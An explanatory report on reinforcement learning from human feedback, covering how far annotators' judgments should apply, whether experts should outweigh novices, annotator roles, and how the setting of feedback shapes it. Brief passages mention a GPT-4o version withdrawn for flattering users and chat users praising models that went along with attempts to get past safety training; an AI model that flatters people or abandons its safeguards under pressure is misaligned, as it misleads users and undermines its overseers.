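# How far human feedback to AI should apply, and whether experts or novices should count for more

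## How human feedback trains a model, and the two choices it raises

Human feedback is any judgment a person gives on an AI model's output that developers then use to train or test the model. It can be a choice between two answers, a rating, a thumbs up or down, a correction or a written comment. The people who give it, called annotators, include paid contractors, specialists such as physicians and lawyers, and ordinary users who click a button under a chatbot's reply. Developers collect these judgments because many qualities they want in a model, such as clarity or a suitable tone, have no definition that a computer could check.

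Each judgment comes from one person in one situation, but the trained model may answer millions of people in situations that person never considered. Developers therefore face two choices. The first is the scope of a piece of feedback, meaning the situations and users it applies to. Local feedback changes the model's behaviour only for the situation, user or group it came from, or for similar ones, while global feedback changes it for everyone. The second is whether an expert's judgment should count for more than a novice's. The usual training procedure has a default answer to each, so developers make both choices even if they never think about them.

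### From a comparison to a changed model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. That text contains errors and bad advice alongside good material, and prediction alone gives the developer no way to favour the good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

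The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt, and the team broke each ranking into preference comparisons, judgments that one of two outputs is better. A ranking of four outputs yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used comparisons from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second language model modified to give any answer a single numerical score. The last step ran without further human judgment. The tuned GPT-3 answered prompts, the reward model scored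 the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the version trained by imitation.

The effect was large. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The main evaluators were the contractors whose preferences had steered the training. That alone would weaken the result, but a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

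A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the annotators' choices to the reward model's scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. Then the numerator is about 4.48, the denominator is about 4.48 + 1.65 = 6.13, and the probability comes to 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters: 11.5 against 10.5 gives the same 73%. Training runs the formula backwards. The developer has the choices and lacks the scores, so the training algorithm adjusts the scores until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 annotators picked A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 73/27, or almost exactly 1. (A fuller version multiplies the gap by a number for how consistently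 a person picks the better option, the rationality parameter, or beta; the plain version gives everyone the same one.)

Real data sets seldom contain 100 votes on a pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so the reward model has to estimate the 73-to-27 split from many similar pairs. If two groups of people reliably disagree about a type of answer, the model can only fit a score between theirs, unless the prompt contains a clue to which group is asking.

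The score also has no fixed zero. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what the single number has to combine: honesty, tone, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. Once training has combined these into one score, nobody can tell from it which part came from where.

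Some developers do without the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues score an answer by how much more likely the tuned model is to produce it than the original model was, and put that score directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones in a single stage, without reinforcement learning, but still uses the same human comparisons.

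### Three things "local" can mean

Writers on feedback use the words local and global for three different contrasts, which are easy to run together.

Feedback can judge a single output or state a general rule. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) divides expert feedback to machine-learning teams into observation-level feedback, which concerns how the model should behave on particular examples, and domain-level feedback, which is a general statement about the task. A radiologist gives observation-level feedback by annotating individual X-ray scans and domain-level feedback by describing which region of a scan deserves attention. *Human-in-the-loop*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Yang and Zelikman (2023), calls these levels local and global and describes the tradeoff between them. Judgments on examples are precise and easy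 to train on, but the developer has to infer the rule behind them and may get it wrong. A stated rule is clear, but someone has to translate it into a change to the model.

That translation can be done in several ways. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a public official asks that a project's chance of funding rise with the population it serves. The team could add data that shows this pattern, penalise the model in training whenever it breaks the pattern, or restrict the model to versions that cannot break it. The size of the change also varies. In the Stanford lecture slides *Human in the Loop*, Yang contrasts a written labelling rule, which a team can apply to more than 10,000 examples, with an annotator who labels 100 by hand, and advises caution about large changes made without much thought.

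Feedback can also apply to one setting or to all settings. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the outputs. Toxic text from a customer-service chatbot is harmful, but the same text may help a team build a filter that detects it, and the contractors could not tell which use a prompt was for.

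The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligned the model to the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, not to human values at large. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give that group's members more weight.

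These contrasts are independent of one another. A preference comparison is as local as feedback can be in the Stanford sense, since it concerns only two outputs. Yet its scope is global in the InstructGPT procedure, because it helps train a reward model that scores every answer for every user. A hospital's instruction to use generic drug names is a general rule, but it applies to only one institution. Settings and groups also differ, even though a hospital ward looks like both. A nurse who goes home and asks a chatbot about a parent's tablets has changed setting but not profession. A patient who reads the ward's screen is in the same setting as the nurses but belongs to a different group.

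From here on, this report is mainly about scope, meaning the settings and groups to which feedback should apply. The difference between an example and a rule matters mostly because a written rule tends to apply more widely than its writer intended.

### Experts, novices and the default

For weighing feedback, an expert is a person with tested or certified competence on the question being judged, and a novice is a person without it. The same person can be an expert on one question and a novice on another. A cardiologist is an expert on whether an answer gives the right dose of a heart drug and probably a novice on whether a contract clause would hold up in court. A single answer can also raise several questions, and the cardiologist who can check the dose may have no tested competence in judging whether a frightened patient would understand the wording.

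The InstructGPT project treated competence in roughly this way. Its contractors had to pass a screening test of how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Passing was evidence of competence only on those matters, and the team generally told contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise for. Yang and Zelikman leave open the harder question of who is expert enough for a given task, and how far several ordinary answers can make up for the lack of one expert answer.

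Much training data doesn't record who gave each judgment or where. Training on all the judgments together without this information is called pooling, and it is the natural result of the procedure above. The loss function that Ouyang and colleagues minimise contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but no term for the annotator or the place. Pooling with equal weights settles both choices, though it can look like a way of postponing them. It applies every judgment to everyone and counts an expert's comparison exactly as much as a novice's. The weights are equal per judgment, not per annotator, so someone who ranks outputs for 2,000 prompts has twenty times the influence of someone who does 100.

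The case for this default is that it uses all the data and that judgments carry over between people to a fair degree. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose data they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and were doing the same paid job under the same instructions. The experiment supports pooling across similar contractors and is only weak evidence that their judgments carry over to the public. Lambert still lists whether workplace labels transfer to end users as an open question.

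### A nurse's correction

An invented example shows how the two choices interact. A nurse uses an AI assistant that the hospital has set up for staff. A patient's blood pressure has dropped, and the doctor's written order already allows nurses to halve the evening tablet when that happens. The nurse asks the assistant how to halve the dose. The reply is correct, but the nurse marks it down because it ends with "ask your doctor before changing the dose".

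This expert judgment is sound on the ward. The doctor has already decided, the nurse is competent to carry out the order, and busy staff learn to skip the last sentence if every reply ends with a warning. For someone at home with the same tablets, the warning may be the most useful part of the answer.

Now suppose the assistant's maker pools the nurse's judgment, and many like it, with the rest of the feedback, and the warning ends up lowering an answer's reward by one point. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then predicts that 73% of people would choose the answer without the warning. If the prompt contains only the question about halving a tablet, the prediction is the same for the nurse and for the person at home, and the next version of the model will tend to drop the warning for both.

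Giving experts more weight makes this worse. If the developer counts each nurse's judgment twice because nurses have medical training, the warning disappears sooner. The nurse was right and competent, and the damage comes entirely from applying the feedback too widely. A better estimate of the nurse's skill would not have prevented it, but applying the feedback only to answers for hospital staff would have. Nobody asked the nurse what a patient at home should read, and the nurse might have kept the warning for that reader.

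### What human labels now sit beside

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback for training. In mathematics and programming, software can check answers. Elsewhere developers often use AI feedback, in which another model judges the answers, though Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI data behind the latest models is unknown outside the companies. Crowd work continues, and Anthropic's July 2026 documentation for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) among the tasks of the company's paid workers. The workforce has shifted toward specialists, who make up 30% of participants on the data-work platform Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026). Many of them write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a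 model uses to grade answers.

Written rubrics raise the same two choices. Physicians' criteria are clinically well grounded, but Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, found it too costly to involve experts in every question, so they had three language models propose criteria and a fourth keep only those that all three supported. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces criteria written for a single question with reusable ones, and reports results competitive with human-written criteria at much lower design cost. Reusable criteria also apply more widely. If physicians with the public in mind reward any answer that tells the reader to consult a doctor before changing a dose, and a developer applies that criterion everywhere, the ward assistant will start giving that unwanted advice again. Grading adds errors too, as *MetaRubric* (2026) documents AI judges that give high marks on a criterion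 even when the answer lacks the information the criterion requires.

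## Deciding what a judgment is meant to tell the developer

When an annotator picks one of two answers, the developer learns only that this person, on that occasion, picked that answer. What follows from it depends on why the developer asked. Suppose the developer reads the same pair and would have chosen the other one. The annotator's choice could be a mistake to correct, a reason for the developer to think again, or a decision to respect even while disagreeing with it. Developers rarely state which of these they have in mind, according to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

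Coyne calls these possibilities *extension*, *evidence* and *authority*. Under extension, annotators stand in for developers who have no time to judge every case, and try to answer as the developers would. The developers can overrule any answer they think is wrong, because the aim is to capture their own view. Under evidence, a judgment is a reason to believe something the developers may not have known, and ignoring it would be irrational. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a dose is right, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Under authority, annotators represent the public, and their decision gives the developers a reason to act whether or not it persuades them.

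Authority is the least familiar of these, and paid workers don't acquire it just by taking the job. Coyne argues that annotators have it only if they are a random or representative group and the developers agree to be bound by their judgments. One objection is that the developers still write the questions, pay the annotators and decide how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. The comparison seems partly right, but the law usually protects an agency's independence, and annotators would have to rely on the developer's promise.

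### What changes with the role

The role settles many of the practical questions in a feedback project. The table sets out Coyne's recommendations.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A typical question | How to check the answers | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People whose judgments match the developers' | Which answer fits company policy best? | Compare with the developers' own labels; agreement among annotators | Usually take the majority |
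| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both of the checks above | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both of the checks above | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

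For community views and authority, the table mostly lists what developers should avoid. The natural check in these cases is to examine the sample, as with an opinion poll.

What a judgment is meant to tell the developer has large effects on training, because it determines how to treat disagreement. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 60 prefer A. If the annotators stand in for the developers, the other 40 look like errors. If the question is which of two doses is correct, the majority is a good guide as long as the annotators do better than chance. By Condorcet's jury theorem, when each of 11 independent judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such judges it is right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority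 of 101 is almost always wrong. Adding more novices who share a misconception makes the majority more likely to be wrong, which is a good reason to ask experts about facts.

If the developer wants to know what a community thinks, the 60–40 split is the answer. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A developer who records only that A won trains the reward model as if everyone preferred A, and the score gap grows as far as the training allows. If judgments are meant to carry authority, majority rule has a different defence, that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. That defence fails for a minority that loses every time, so Coyne allows that annotators from such a group may need extra weight.

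The developer's choice of role therefore settles much of the question about experts and novices. For questions of fact, people with tested competence should count for more. For questions about a community's views, the developer needs a representative sample, in which a professor of linguistics gets one vote on whether a word is offensive. If the role is extension, the best annotator is whoever best predicts the developers' judgments, who may be a novice with a good sense of the company's style. If the role is authority, expertise doesn't matter, because the annotators' claim depends on whom they represent.

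Judgments about harm are more complicated. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can notice, to argue that the people an output would hurt can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss. If Coyne is right, developers who want evidence about harm need a varied pool of raters, and some of the people best placed to judge will not have passed any test.

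Annotators need instructions that convey the role the developer has chosen for them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. The second decided whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, given only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The third answered the same question as the second using detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time. Changing the question and adding a short definition made almost no difference to agreement, and annotators given only that definition seem to have fallen back on their own views. The experiment covers a single contentious task, but it suggests that developers who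 want annotators to apply a policy have to write it out at length.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic selected annotators

The training method doesn't require a choice of role, which may be why early projects made the choice with so little discussion. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, quote Leike and colleagues, who in 2018 described the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". That is true of the algorithm, which accepts comparisons from anyone, but it can't be true of a data set, because somebody has to pick the annotators and tell them what to look for.

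OpenAI's researchers mostly wanted annotators to reproduce the researchers' judgment. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they sent the data company Scale AI instructions and about 100 example comparisons they had made themselves. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they checked how often labellers preferred the same summary as a researcher. On one set of summaries, the labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. Since the researchers disagreed among themselves, a labeller who matches them 77% of the time may be doing about as well as anyone could.

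Ouyang and colleagues screened labellers for InstructGPT with a four-part test. The first two parts measured agreement with the researchers on flagging sensitive text and on ranking outputs, with a soft cutoff at 75%. In the third, candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7 with a soft cutoff at 6. In the fourth, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Once hired, labellers could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

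Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Because they wanted to test a training technique rather than define good behaviour, they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They identified the roughly 20 workers who had supplied about 80% of the data and assessed them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They didn't filter anyone by agreement, and they later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

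Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and the Anthropic project as evidence, and the label changes how to read the 63%. It would be a poor result for extension, but for evidence it means little until somebody checks the answers against an independent standard. The crowdworkers did not do well by such a standard on matters of fact. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback no longer penalises a model's errors properly once they become subtle enough. They also hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, but this crowd was small, and normally only the worker holding a conversation judged the responses in it.

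Neither project gave its annotators authority in Coyne's sense. Coyne finds such authority in jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues in which the person building a classifier states which groups should decide its output and in what proportions. This authority is limited, since the builder picks the jury.

### Which role fits which question

Coyne proposes choosing a role by asking what would make an answer right. If the standard holds regardless of what anyone believes, annotators should supply evidence about facts. If it consists of what some community believes or values, they should supply evidence about that community's views. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither kind of standard settles the matter, either extension or authority can fit, and the choice depends on other considerations. A company's interest in how its product speaks to people and the wish to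 keep someone clearly responsible for harm both favour extension, while wide effects on the public favour authority.

Coyne works through several examples. Whether a model should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and the company has a property interest in its product's style, so extension fits, perhaps combined with evidence about what customers like. Whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music depends on community standards, so the developer needs evidence of the community's views. Whether a model has judged a medication dose correctly is a question of fact. Coyne would consult annotators here because developers know no more about doses than annotators do. But that would be equally true if the annotators were novices, so the better reason is that a developer can recruit pharmacists.

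In a less clear-cut example, Coyne asks whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, and treats this as a question of authority. Who won is a matter of fact, as Coyne acknowledges, and a representative panel has no standing to change it. The panel could reasonably decide whether the model should engage with the question at all. An annotator who compares a direct answer with a refusal is responding both to who won and to whether the model should engage.

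The nurse who marked down a reply for saying "ask your doctor before changing the dose" also gave a mixed judgment. Whether the reply halved the dose correctly is a question of fact, which the nurse was competent to judge and had no complaint about. Whether the warning wastes time on that ward is also a question of fact, and the nurse is probably the best witness to it. The usual length of replies is a matter of style for the hospital or the assistant's maker to decide. Reasonable people disagree about how much inconvenience to accept for the sake of the occasional reader who would halve a dose dangerously.

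A thumbs-down doesn't distinguish between these, so the maker has to guess. As medical evidence, it suggests that the warning is wrong, which the nurse doesn't believe. As evidence about users' views, it reflects only a sample of one hospital's staff. As an exercise of authority, it doesn't extend to patients at home, whom the nurse doesn't represent. Asking the nurse in what role they were judging would at least have exposed the gap before training.

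The same data could easily include the opposite judgment. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers in their detailed instructions that the model should encourage users to seek expert advice on important or sensitive questions. A crowdworker who followed this would reward the sentence that the nurse marked down. The crowdworker would be applying the developers' policy to a new case and the nurse would be reporting what happens on a ward, but the pooled data would show only that they disagreed.

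### Three ways of confusing the roles

Coyne calls a project *self-defeating* when its parts work against one another. For example, a developer might want to learn community standards but remove annotators who disagree with the developer. Such screening is routine. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria. Both make sense for questions of fact, but in a survey of opinion they exclude dissenters whose views the developer set out to collect.

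Coyne finds minor cases of self-defeat in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic projects. The criticism of Anthropic seems fair. The researchers talked with their selected workers daily on the messaging service Slack and discussed difficult cases there, which brought their own views into judgments that they had otherwise left to the workers. The criticism of InstructGPT is weaker. Coyne objects that its developers selected for agreement with themselves and also asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood. But Coyne also allows extension and evidence to combine when the developers' own aim is to track something outside themselves. Researchers who want their model not to offend groups they know little about have every reason to choose stand-ins who know more. (Coyne also thinks that evidence and authority can combine, as they do in a jury, whereas authority and extension can't,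 because selecting people for agreement destroys their independence.)

*Fragmentation* happens when vague instructions leave annotators to guess their role, so that the data mix company policy, private opinion and estimates of what the public thinks. The hate speech experiment, where annotators with only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving their personal feelings, is better evidence of this than Coyne's example, an InstructGPT instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That sentence comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which define each term with a list of sample behaviours, and all 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. Still, annotators can find a task clear and differ about whose standard to apply. The same instructions invite personal preference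 by suggesting that annotators decide borderline cases by considering which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

*Misattribution* is a mismatch between how a company describes its feedback and how it collects it. A company might drop annotators who disagree with its staff, then announce that independent experts or members of the public shaped its model. The annotators would then appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs, although the company had kept control. Coyne presents this as a risk and doesn't document a company doing it deliberately. InstructGPT is close to a counterexample, since Ouyang and colleagues said in print whose preferences they were using.

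### Judgments that mix fact and value

Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and method of counting. This works best if people can answer each question independently of the others, and there is reason to doubt that they always can.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested splitting a judgment into questions of fact and a rule applied to the answers. They wrote simple rules, such as a dress code and a school meal policy, and gathered 2,000 images or comments for each of four settings. For every item, 20 people said which features were present, for instance whether a meal was high in sugar, and software then applied the rule. Another 20 people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although logically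 the two methods should give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Telling people the setting in which the features mattered did not remove it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgment.

Models trained on the feature answers were correspondingly harsher than people. Using those answers reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. A developer who asks pharmacists only whether an answer lacks a warning, and has software reject every answer that does, may therefore end up with a stricter assistant than the same pharmacists would have chosen. The study used crowdworkers and deliberately simple rules, so its result may not carry over to specialists. It shows that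 answers to a factual question are a poor substitute for a judgment about whether something is acceptable, but not that splitting is a mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which method applies a rule correctly.

Splitting also leaves annotators with conflicts inside each question. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. An annotator might want the reply to be accurate, to refer the user to experts and to reduce the user's anxiety. The preferred reply depends on how the annotator ranks those aims, but the recorded choice doesn't include the ranking. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every preference judgment as interpreting the request, connecting it to vague principles and deciding which of them comes first. Coyne partly concedes this, noting that even helpfulness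 breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Any of these could probably be divided again, and Coyne gives no rule for where to stop.

### Cost, and conflicts between the separate answers

Separate pipelines also take more resources, which Coyne discusses mainly in terms of computing. Coyne replies that some projects already separate their data, as Bai and colleagues did for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that one experimental study found that judgments on separate aspects worked better than overall ones. Coyne accepts that at some point the benefit of adding pipelines would not justify the extra resources.

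Paying for enough annotators is probably the harder problem. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. Fifty annotators on each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 comparison prompts would mean 1.65 million ranking tasks, whereas OpenAI mostly paid for one per prompt. Developers can greatly reduce that number by sending each pool only some of the prompts, since many, such as requests for a shopping list, rarely raise questions of offensiveness. The results from Balagopalan and colleagues also suggest that a smaller number of answers to the right question can be more useful than many answers to the wrong one. But most developers can't afford a representative sample for every contested prompt.

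Pipelines can conflict even if money is no obstacle. Pharmacists may prefer the answer with the fullest warnings while a sample of users prefers the shortest, and the model has to give one answer. One of Coyne's two replies is that any system with a single reward score already weighs such qualities against one another, so the problem is not unique to separate pipelines. This is correct, and separate pipelines at least make the weights visible. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness data, and the reverse was also true. Training on both solved much of the problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the balance. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest. Developers therefore still have to choose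 the weights, though a bad choice does less harm in a larger model.

Coyne's other reply is that the three roles also apply to the choice of weights, but that doesn't solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues treated the weights as theirs to set, and told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For the ward assistant, reasonable people disagree about how to trade off a quick answer against a cautious one, so Coyne's rule doesn't allow the pharmacists' view to be treated as evidence of a correct answer. The rule leaves both extension and authority open, so it doesn't settle whether the company or a representative panel should set the weight.

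## Recording the setting in which feedback was given

A judgment also depends on the circumstances in which a person gives it. A nurse who marks down a warning in the middle of a shift might leave the same warning alone during a paid rating task at home. A developer who can't tell which of these happened will find it hard to decide where the judgment applies. Lambert and colleagues put the problem as a list of open questions about what they call data collection contexts:

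- Can preferences that people give at work match what the researchers intended, and do they carry over to the model's users?
- Would volunteers answer differently from paid workers?
- How does context shape preferences, and how does the resulting data affect the finished model?
- How could a developer measure the influence of the interface?
- Does labelling many items in a row change what a person prefers?
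- Do professional crowdworkers follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values?

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) identifies seven qualities of good feedback from a survey of 141 papers. One is context independence, the extent to which feedback does not depend on the context of the interaction. That context can be internal, meaning that the developer's analysis already includes it, like the rival answer in a comparison, or external, such as the judge's culture or surroundings. The paper's basic proposal is to record contextual factors beside each judgment and check whether the judgments vary with them.

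| Feedback may depend on | How Metz and colleagues would measure it |
|---|---|
| The task | Ask whether correct behaviour changes with circumstances, and if so record them |
| The user | Record what the judge knows at the time of each judgment |
| The interface | Vary the design, for example the number of options, and compare the answers |
| The model | Collect feedback at several points in training and compare |
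| Earlier feedback | Analyse a judge's answers as a sequence, not as isolated items |

Recording the setting doesn't produce a single score, and each comparison between settings needs a baseline, because people change their minds even when nothing else changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged the same pairs of answers in two sessions and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If a developer moved raters to a new interface and a third of their choices changed, the developer would learn almost nothing about the interface, because about as many might have changed without the move.

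### Paid raters and people with their own questions

Feedback collected in different settings favors different qualities. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares votes from public "arena" sites, where visitors choose between anonymous models, with two research data sets. Arena visitors gave roughly no credit for being less harmful and, unlike people in the other data sets, did not appear to prefer polite answers. The data sets also contain different prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the topic.

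Everyday users differ among themselves too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly test models, with WildChat, where people used GPT models free of charge for daily tasks in return for sharing their conversation logs. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average. In LMSYS they were of the lowest quality, and many were attempts to get past the model's safety training, with the user praising the model for going along. A developer who trains on praise without recording where it came from may reward exactly that. (Approval can also mislead without any bad intent, as in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.)

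People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, while outsiders have to guess. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 dialogues in which the user's satisfaction rating and an outside annotator's were at least two points apart. Annotators had missed some things that annoyed users, such as impolite or out-of-date replies, and users and annotators often differed over length. Letting annotators consult one another and revise their ratings brought those ratings closer to the users', but did little to improve agreement about which dialogue was better.

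In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' chats with an AI assistant, annotators labeled only whether the programmer seemed satisfied, because the researchers considered correctness extremely hard to judge without fully understanding what the programmer was trying to do. But having written the prompt helps with only some questions. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact knows what they wanted to learn, but usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

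*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) built its data set from both users' own prompts and prompts written in advance. Users' own prompts covered real needs better, while the prewritten ones let the researchers see how people disagree about the same question.

Instructions change judgments as well, as the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public data set, researchers told annotators of computer code to check for sufficient comments and an established coding style. A preference for heavily commented code in that data partly reflects the instruction. A developer who pools the data with ordinary users' votes should know that the users received no such instruction.

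### The interface, the time and what the judge could see

An interface limits what a judge can express. In PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants scored several answers from 1 to 100. In the Community Alignment data, participants only picked the best of four. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that scoring four answers gives six pairwise comparisons if there are no ties, and some idea of the margins, while picking a favourite gives three comparisons and doesn't rank the other three answers.

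AI suggestions shown on the screen can also influence feedback. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task shifted toward the labels an AI system had suggested. The experiment does not show whether specialists would be less influenced. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used a simple precaution, revealing the AI's label only after the annotator had made a first judgment.

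The evidence about time is less direct. Metz and colleagues suggest tracking response times through a session as a rough sign of effort. For *WhoSaidIt*, annotators marked what sentences revealed about their speakers in more than 10,000 items, and an expert later reviewed a subset. The annotators' labels were mostly right, but they had often missed about half of the labels they should have applied. For example, they missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the subset consisted of disputed cases and the expert had refined guidelines and more time.

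A project can test directly whether labelling for a long time affects the labels. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an irritating turn of phrase, took 40 items that each annotator had labelled early in a batch and repeated them later under new identifiers. Any systematic difference between the two sets of labels would be drift.

A judge may lack facts that matter, like the contractors who could not tell whether toxic text was meant for a customer or a filter. A judge may also rely on a fact that never reaches the training data, called hidden context. The doctor's written order on the nurse's ward is hidden context because it explains the thumbs-down but appears nowhere in the prompt.

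### The model being judged

A rating also depends on what the judge has come to expect of the model. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked through the green squares, some an alright dog that took a roundabout route to avoid them, and some a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the same roundabout route.

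Workers rewarded the dog's first step when it was an improvement on earlier behaviour and punished the same step otherwise. Their average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The last two averages did not differ significantly, but the first differed clearly from both.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

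$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value the learner normally gets from that situation. Suppose three possible steps are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst one, the middle step has an advantage of about +5. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, the middle step has an advantage of about −5, although its value hasn't changed. The researchers think it is sensible to teach by rating actions against the learner's current behaviour in this way. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, and they used it to teach a robot five behaviours. Developers run into trouble when they treat such ratings as fixed scores. A rating depends partly on the model version it was given to, so a thumbs-up for an early chatbot that finally got a date right is little guide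 to rating its successor.

Preference comparisons avoid some of this. Both answers follow the same prompt, so V is the same for each and cancels when the two are subtracted. In the example, the middle step beats the worst by 5 points whichever learner the judge has in mind. But Q still includes what the learner will do next, so the judge's beliefs about the learner can still affect the comparison.

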